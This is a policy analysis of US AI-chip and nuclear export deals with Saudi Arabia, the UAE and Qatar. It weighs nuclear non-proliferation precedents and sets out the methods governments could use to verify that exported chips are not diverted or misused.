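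Defenders of the deal argue that the Saudis would otherwise buy from Russia or China under fewer controls. Saudi Arabia has sought bids for its first two reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, so it has good alternatives to American reactors, but its alternatives for enrichment are much worse. Russia and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and have not supplied the kingdom with enrichment technology. Russia's Rosatom also has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own fuel, since it prefers to sell a reactor with a lifetime's supply. Washington probably could have refused enrichment without a rival providing it instead, though it might have lost the reactor sales.

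The US and Saudi energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent the text to Congress on 24 August. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force later that month. If Congress adjourns for good before the review period ends, the period restarts under the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Trump has insisted that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, so it could take effect without Saudi Arabia joining and still lead to no exports.

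The UAE signed early and accepted the toughest terms, while Saudi Arabia waited and got looser ones. Divide-and-conquer offers would have given the looser terms to the country that signed first.

### Why treaties, side deals and exclusion go together

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) bases its explanation on the cost of compliance instead of the order of signing. In its model, the existing nuclear powers want pairs of rival countries to give up nuclear weapons. A country that arms alone gains z from its advantage and spends c on the weapons, for a net payoff of z − c, while its rival gets −z. If both arm, each gets −c, and if neither does, each gets 0.

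The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a sanction *d* for staying out. If the rival gives up its weapons, a country prefers joining and complying to staying out when a ≥ z − c − d. If the rival arms, it prefers to do so when a − z ≥ −c − d, which is the same condition. In both cases

a + d ≥ z − c.

If z is 9 and c is 3, the reward and the sanction together must be worth at least 6. A threatened sanction worth 2 therefore lowers the necessary reward from 6 to 4.

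A country can also sign and then cheat. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and the cheat then loses the reward a and suffers a penalty s. When its rival complies, a country gains nothing by cheating as long as p(a + s) ≥ z − c. Better inspection therefore reduces the total reward and penalty needed. With the same numbers, that total must be at least 12 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, but only 8 if they catch three-quarters.

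A single treaty takes only one negotiation, but it has to offer every member enough to satisfy the most reluctant one. Separate deals give each country only what it needs, but each deal requires its own negotiation. Suppose three countries would each give up weapons for 2 units, a fourth for 5 and a fifth for 6, and each negotiation, including one for a treaty, costs 2 units.

| Approach | Rewards | Negotiating costs | Total |
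|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty with the same reward for all | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Five separate deals | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| A treaty that offers 2, with extra deals for the two reluctant countries | 17 | 6 | 23 |

The mixture costs least here because the countries' demands differ. If all five wanted 4 each, a uniform treaty would cost 22 and separate deals would cost 30. A sixth country that demanded 20 would stay outside if its disarmament were worth only 10 to the nuclear powers, and they might punish it to deter others from holding out.

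Verdier finds all three groups in the history of the NPT. Countries such as Mexico and Senegal had little use for nuclear weapons and signed for the treaty's ordinary benefits. South Korea needed more persuasion. When it planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in South Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Verdier finds a statistical relationship between the burden of compliance for countries, the inducements they received and their decisions to join.

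The theory fits the Gulf agreements fairly well. The UAE did not want to enrich uranium, so it gave up little by promising not to. Saudi Arabia wanted to keep that option and demanded much more in return for limiting it. But the theory doesn't explain why the United States accepted terms in 2026 that it had refused for more than a decade. Saudi Arabia's burden of compliance probably changed less than American priorities did.

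An equivalent system for chips would publish minimum conditions for all buyers, add terms where needed, and deny chips to buyers that refuse. The United States already imposes extra terms on some buyers and excludes others, but its minimum conditions for all buyers are limited and there is no shared inspector.

### The exemption for India

Verdier's model treats the suppliers as a single actor. Their unity came under pressure in July 2005, when President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they wanted to open nuclear trade. India had nuclear weapons, had never signed the NPT, and did not let inspectors into all its facilities. According to *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, the United States had helped create over 30 years the rules that stood in the way of this trade.

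Congress exempted India from some requirements of American law in 2006. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on inspecting all facilities, and Congress approved the 123 agreement soon afterwards. The group decides by consensus, so the suppliers formally stayed united, but they did so by changing a rule at the request of the United States, their most powerful member, for a country the rule was meant to exclude.

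The exemption brought India partly into the system. India later signed an Additional Protocol, though critics consider it weak. The commercial benefits the Bush administration promised have not appeared, since no American company has sold India a reactor.

In 2026 the United States again wanted terms weaker than the common standard. The group's guidelines allow a substitute for the Additional Protocol, such as a regional inspection system, and American officials might argue that the US–Saudi safeguards agreement qualifies. The Arms Control Association thinks it does not, and warns that other suppliers could make similar exceptions for their own partners. Similarly, a chip suppliers' group might stop the Netherlands or Japan from undercutting the United States, but it could do little if the United States wanted to relax the standard for a wartime ally, as it did for the UAE in July 2026.

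### How far chips resemble uranium

Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology because fewer suppliers have to agree. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Until about 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union controlled nearly all nuclear fuel, which helped them close a loophole in the NPT by demanding inspections of all nuclear facilities, even in countries that had not signed the treaty.

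Inspectors can count both uranium and chips, but an inventory of chips reveals less because it shows where they are but not what their users have made with them. Uranium enriched beyond the declared level can leave traces that inspectors find in samples from the site. A training run leaves no such traces, and a spy can copy the resulting model weights and take them abroad.

A reactor runs for decades and needs fuel throughout, which is why the UAE's agreement lasts 30 years and American conditions on the material continue after it ends. Chips become outdated so quickly that a right to demand them back would soon be worth little, but the supplier can check a buyer's record before each new purchase. Short agreements with regular renewals may therefore suit chips better than a long one modelled on nuclear agreements.

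A nuclear agreement can concentrate on what happens in the buyer's territory, but a chip agreement also has to cover customers in other countries, who can use the chips over the internet. Governments own or closely supervise most nuclear plants, whereas companies will run most of the Gulf's AI data centres. These companies have promised their customers confidentiality, so the government that signs the agreement may not know how the chips are being used.

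The closest resemblance may be between the proposed black-box enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia and an American-run data centre in the Gulf. In both, American staff would control a sensitive technology on foreign soil, and the host might learn its secrets or seize the building. A seized plant would probably be more dangerous than a seized data centre, because it could keep producing bomb material for years.

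### An inspection agency for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Like the IAEA, it would spread the technology's benefits and check that countries followed the rules. It would grow out of existing cooperation between national AI safety institutes, starting with tests of the most advanced models and later trying out data centre inspections. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would serve the same role as the NPT, allowing only countries whose regulation of advanced AI met the agency's standards to import the best chips.

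This would give buyers a strong reason to accept *safety* conditions, which the bilateral chip deals have left out. It would also separate judging compliance from negotiating the sale. When Washington both negotiates investment and judges compliance, it may be tempted to overlook violations by a valuable partner. An agency would be less tempted, although powerful members could still put pressure on it. Buyers would also face one set of inspectors instead of a different team for each supplier.

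The main objection is that such an agency might inspect only huge clusters when advanced models could be trained without them. Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous clusters, which few companies can afford and nobody can easily hide. He acknowledges that the proposal would lose much of its appeal if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites. For example, if the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that now takes 50,000 H100s would take only about 620 after four years, fewer than the roughly 760 at which BIS's new remote-access control begins. An agency that inspected only huge clusters would miss such a run, but inspecting every cluster of 620 chips would mean visiting a vast number of ordinary businesses.

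The objection is weaker if the greatest dangers come from the newest models, which would still need the largest clusters. The agency would then give governments a few years' warning of what smaller groups will be able to do, though it could not permanently prevent those groups from gaining those abilities.

Politics is a more immediate obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they negotiated the NPT, but both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have not reached a similar understanding on AI, and the White House has rejected global governance of it. Time is also short, and nuclear inspection developed slowly. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the Additional Protocol came only 40 years later, in response to two secret weapons programmes.

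The Saudi agreement is a more modest precedent, in which IAEA inspectors carry out terms that two governments negotiated privately. Chip suppliers and buyers could similarly hire a common inspector before agreeing on how to regulate AI. The inspector could report missing chips or unapproved customers, but it would have no authority to investigate whether a model was dangerous until the governments wrote that into their deals.

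## How compliance is checked

Suppliers and buyers of AI chips don't yet share an inspection body, so the US government has to check its deals itself. It can do so at several points between a chip's sale and its use. The governments involved have published little about how this works in the Gulf, but US law and the record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) elsewhere give a fair idea of what the checks can achieve.

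### From sale to use

Checking begins before any chips ship, when an exporter applies for a licence and BIS can attach conditions. When BIS lists a company as an approved recipient, as it did with G42, one review replaces many. BIS expects the UAE's new status to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year, according to the Federal Register text. This is more than a small loss of oversight, because each application lets BIS ask questions about a shipment and can cover thousands of chips.

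Companies do most of the customer checks. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to check whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau owns or controls their customers, even indirectly. These companies earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away, but American export law partly corrects for this by treating a company that deliberately avoids learning something as if it had known it.

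Exporters have to keep records for five years and file details of controlled exports in the Automated Export System, a government database. The database covers only goods leaving the United States, so if a server goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi, the US government has to rely on the companies' own records or demand reports as a condition of the sale.

Once the chips are running, the operator's logs can show how much computing power each account used, but not who ultimately controls the account. Remote-access controls therefore need ownership checks as well as logs.

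| Stage | What a check can establish | What is public about the Gulf deals |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or listing | Whether BIS trusts the recipient | The UAE's list of approved companies; no Saudi or Qatari licence conditions |
| Customer checks | Who owns the buyer, or rents from it | Qatar's deal requires them; no details |
| Shipment records | How many chips a seller sent, and where | The general rules on records; no delivery figures |
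| Visits | Whether the chips are still at the site | An American export-control officer works in the UAE; no published right of entry |
| Remote-access controls | Which accounts used the chips, and how much | The November 2026 rule; Qatar's own terms are unpublished |
| Reports by the buyer | What the buyer says it has and does | G42 and Humain had to report under their 2025 approvals; no contents |
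| Withdrawal of approval | – | G42's and Core42's listings lapse in 2027 unless BIS renews them; no other penalties specific to the deals |

The U.S. Department of Commerce has not said whether BIS's monitoring of Qatar involves visits, paperwork or both, how often BIS will check, or whether anyone outside the two governments will see the results.

### Visits by American officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls a visit to a foreign recipient an end-use check. It completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. In the other 1,786, officers checked whether goods already shipped were where they should be. These figures cover everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to machine tools, and the bureau does not say how many checks involved AI chips.

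Export control officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 1,600. BIS had only about a dozen such officers in 2025, so each averaged two or three checks a week. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security. The post in the UAE has traditionally served neighbouring countries too. The annual report doesn't give the number of officers for any country.

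Enforcement staffing at BIS may be improving. The bureau reports a "major ramp-up" in 2026, and Congress raised its budget for that year by 23 per cent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. But American officers have no police powers abroad and need the host government's cooperation. If BIS cannot verify a company, it can add the company to a public "Unverified List", and exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions to supply that company.

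An officer who does get in would not have to count every chip. If a share m of the chips on the operator's inventory is missing, and the officer picks n of them at random and asks to see them, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − m)^n.

Suppose 1,000 chips are missing from an inventory of 100,000. A random check of 300 would find at least one missing chip 95 per cent of the time. If only 100 chips were missing, the same check would do so 26 per cent of the time. One missing chip proves little, since it may be away for repair, but it would justify a fuller count. A handful of officers could therefore check a few giant campuses, but they would find it much harder to check hundreds of small buyers, each of which needs its own visit.

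### What a chip's location can and cannot show

Between visits, a chip could report where it is. In the most discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, or "ping", which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sends the ping, the chip can be at most about 100 × t kilometres from the server, because the signal has to go there and back.

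If a chip replies to a server in Abu Dhabi after 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of the server. It could not be in China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. But it could be in Qatar or on part of the Iranian coast, which are also within 500 kilometres. Indirect routes and busy equipment delay real signals, which makes a chip seem farther away than it is, so the method gives only a maximum distance. Pings from several servers can narrow the area.

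Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer pings in its place, so the security of the hardware matters as much as the timing. A chip that does not answer may be stolen, broken or switched off. If 1 per cent of Qatar's 300,000 chips were out of contact in a given week, BIS would have 3,000 unresponsive chips to account for. It would probably use the pings to decide which sites to visit.

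Location verification also cannot show who is using a chip or for what. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Abu Dhabi doesn't move any hardware, so every location check would look normal.

Nvidia already has some technology for locating chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Customers run the tool voluntarily, which is useful for honest customers, but an enforcement tool would also have to work on dishonest ones.

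### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands within one. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip had been illegally diverted.

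The bill would set a common rule for checking, which Washington could not waive for one Gulf state in return for an investment, at least not openly. But the bill uses "mechanism" broadly, to include pings, facility inspections and companies' own statements about where their chips are, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. It would learn much less from companies' statements than from pings or inspections. The bill also asks for verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

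Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, so an operator with something to hide could prepare for the inspectors. The criticism is sound because the 95 per cent figure in the sampling example depends on the officer choosing the chips and the operator not knowing the date. But the bill's wording doesn't forbid surprise visits. The department could require them in its regulations, and could also act before the one-year deadline.

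The industry questions whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe. The two sides may partly have different standards in mind, since a rough location for a cooperative customer's chip is far easier to provide than a location that resists tampering.

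In early December the bill came close to becoming law. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and he agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that all three were in the House's final version and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The year before, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar chip measure removed from the defence bill.

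The package would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, Shepardson and Freifeld report. BIS already introduced such a requirement in November, but the new law would stop the agency from simply repealing it.

### How many chips go astray

Nobody knows how many chips reach unauthorised users, and the available figures measure different things.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They worked from reported cases and signs of an active resale market. The range is wide because they also had to judge how much trade goes unreported, and that judgement is uncertain.

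The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. At around $30,000 per chip, that would be about 33,000 chips, but the number was probably lower because smuggled chips cost more.

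The largest single figure comes from prosecutors. In March 2026 they charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to unlawfully export $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. No court has yet tested the allegation. If it is accurate, this one scheme would equal more than half of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a year's smuggling, which is about $4.2 billion at $30,000 a chip. That would mean either that investigators found one of the biggest smuggling routes or that the median is too low.

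None of these sources gives a figure for the Gulf, so they can't show whether chips sold under the Gulf deals are being diverted. They also count only hardware, so they would miss a Chinese company that legally rented chips in Malaysia before November 2026, even though it got much of the same benefit.

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is about a sixth of the 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But the smuggled chips may be more capable than the approved ones, and their buyers may include China's armed forces and others the US government would never approve.

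### When cheating does not pay

The condition is much the same as for cheating on the nuclear treaty. A recipient that cares only about its own costs and benefits will comply if

chance of detection × loss on detection ≥ gain from diversion.

If diversion would bring a gain of 100 and detection a loss of 400, the chance of detection has to be at least 25 per cent to deter diversion. If all suppliers cut off the offender and the loss rises to 800, 12.5 per cent is enough.

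With a 50 per cent chance of detection, a loss of 200 would be enough to deter a violation, and a supplier is more likely to impose a mild penalty than a severe one.

The threat of losing future access deters a national champion more easily than a small trader. Suppose QAI, Qatar's AI company, could resell 1,000 chips at a profit of $15,000 each, or $15 million in total. If being caught would lose it future access worth $600 million, a chance of detection above 2.5 per cent would deter it. A trading company with no other business may lose only its name, in which case even certain detection would not deter it unless its owners faced prison. This may be why the best-known cases involve intermediaries rather than state-backed buyers.

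A national champion could still cheat for reasons other than money, such as a favour from Beijing. A manager could also secretly rent out computing power for personal gain while the country bears the loss. Penalties on the country give its government a reason to police its companies, which is presumably why BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule.

### Whether the supplier would punish

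Detection does not deter violations if the supplier leaves them unpunished. If Washington punished only half of the violations it found, the chance of detection needed for deterrence in the first example would double from 25 to 50 per cent.

Washington could have good reasons to ignore a violation. Cutting off Abu Dhabi would hurt American cloud companies, which reportedly will use four-fifths of the chips there, and offend a government that helped the United States against Iran. Punishing Saudi Arabia could endanger arms sales and investment. The supplier gains from punishing a violation mainly because other buyers notice, and it loses that benefit if both governments keep the violation secret.

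The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly avoided this problem by penalizing sellers. It reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million the year before. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, and Washington does not lose an ally by fining a Californian company. The best evidence that Washington will act against partners is the licence requirement it imposed in November 2026 on Singapore, a Pax Silica member, but that was a precaution against a whole country's traders. Washington has not yet had to decide in public whether to cut off a Gulf company for breaking its terms.

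A deal can make punishment more believable by making it smaller or automatic. If chips arrive in yearly batches, the supplier can withhold the next batch without seizing anything. An approval that expires, like G42's, makes the punishment automatic, because the approval ends unless BIS renews it. But a president who wants to keep an ally happy can still renew it.

### One country's checks or shared ones

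Several suppliers could pool their checks, or pay a common inspector. Each approach has advantages.

| | Washington checks alone | Suppliers check together |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It sees American licences and intelligence, but only part of what a buyer gets elsewhere | They can compare sales and refusals, but may hold back intelligence |
| Cost | Washington pays for every visit | They share the cost, after paying to set up a system |
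| Secrecy | Fewer people see a buyer's secrets, and violations are easier to hide | More people see them, and violations are harder to hide |
| Speed | One government can act within a day | They first have to agree on the facts and the response |
| Trust | The buyer may fear spying or commercial pressure, and outsiders have to take Washington's word | Outsiders have more reason to believe the result, but the buyer has to trust more governments |

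Two suppliers that share information can deter a violation that neither could deter alone. Suppose each has an independent 10 per cent chance of spotting it. Together they have a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent chance, which is more than the 12.5 per cent needed for deterrence when both cut off the offender.

Today the gain on chips would be smaller than this, because the United States controls nearly all the leading chips and can impose most of the loss by itself. Other countries could contribute more by providing evidence. Malaysian customs officials and Taiwanese server makers see shipments that don't appear in American databases. An independent finding would also make it more embarrassing for the US government to ignore a violation by a favoured partner.

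According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, recent bilateral trade agreements require several countries to align with American export controls and coordinate with the United States on enforcement. Each partner then shares information with the United States, but not necessarily with the other partners.

The case for leaving the checks to Washington is that it could start sooner and inspect more closely than a new agency. An American officer is already in the UAE, whereas a new agency would need a treaty, a budget and staff. A buyer may also show one ally what it would never show a committee that includes its rivals. Washington got G42 to remove its Huawei equipment, a more intrusive step than any that a large group of governments has agreed to on AI. A government that depends on the United States for fighters and air defence as well as chips has strong reasons to let an American officer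 inspect.

But acting alone does not guarantee speed. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, a year that included a 43-day government shutdown, and took 62 days on average. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A single government may be no quicker than a group of governments if one official can block almost any licence. The intrusive G42 terms also date from a time when the US government wanted them. By July 2026 it was willing to let the same company have chips without a licence.

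### Coordination without inspectors: the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments can also share information without joint inspections, as they do through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Founded in 1996, it brings together 42 countries that export arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree on lists of items to control, and each government writes its own rules and decides on its own licences.

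Members tell each other about certain sales they have refused. A member may approve a sale of a sensitive item even if another member refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years, but it is supposed to notify the rest within 60 days. The arrangement has no inspectors or penalties, so members can learn from it that one supplier is undercutting another but not whether a buyer kept its commitments.

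A similar exchange could help with chips. If American, Dutch and Japanese officials told each other which export licences they had refused, a company that could not buy chips would find it harder to buy the machines to make them. Hosts of data centres could warn each other about customers that had hidden who owned them. This would cost little and would not require on-site inspections.

But Wassenaar's membership is poorly suited to the AI trade. Russia is a member and can block changes to the control lists because they require consensus. China, Taiwan, Singapore and the Gulf states are not members. A similar arrangement for chips would work better with a smaller group of suppliers, the main host countries, and a rule that no single member can block updates to the list.

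### Checking what the chips do

Most of these methods check where chips are and who has them. Verifying safety conditions requires evidence of what the chips compute, which is harder to get without exposing trade secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how governments could check each other's large-scale AI work in data centres with thousands of high-end chips. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. If one approach failed or a government evaded it, the others might still detect a violation.

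The attached devices are the most interesting part for a buyer and a supplier that distrust each other, because neither has to trust the chip's designer. Such a check might work as follows:

1. A sealed device on the network cables records short digital fingerprints of the data that pass between chips.
2. The operator declares what the chips were doing, such as answering customers' questions or training a particular model.
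3. Inspectors pick moments at random, and the operator repeats that piece of work on a small cluster that both sides have secured.
4. If the fingerprints match, the declaration was true for that moment. The inspectors learn this without taking away the model or the customers' data.

By the same sampling formula, if 1 per cent of the work did not match the declaration, 300 random samples would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If the devices covered all of an operator's chips, the operator could not hide a large training run among ordinary requests for long. The devices could not detect chips the operator had never declared, so governments would still need shipment records, whistleblowers and intelligence to find those.

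The proposal is a long way from use, as developers have yet to build or stress-test some of the technology. Baker and colleagues also warn that the system needs safeguards against abuse, since whoever controls the monitors could gain power over everyone else's AI. The United States and Qatar could try the devices in one data centre without waiting for a worldwide treaty. This would be quicker than negotiating with China and would show whether the devices slow down the chips or leak customers' secrets. The two governments would have to let outside experts test the equipment, because other governments will not rely on a monitor that only its owners have examined.
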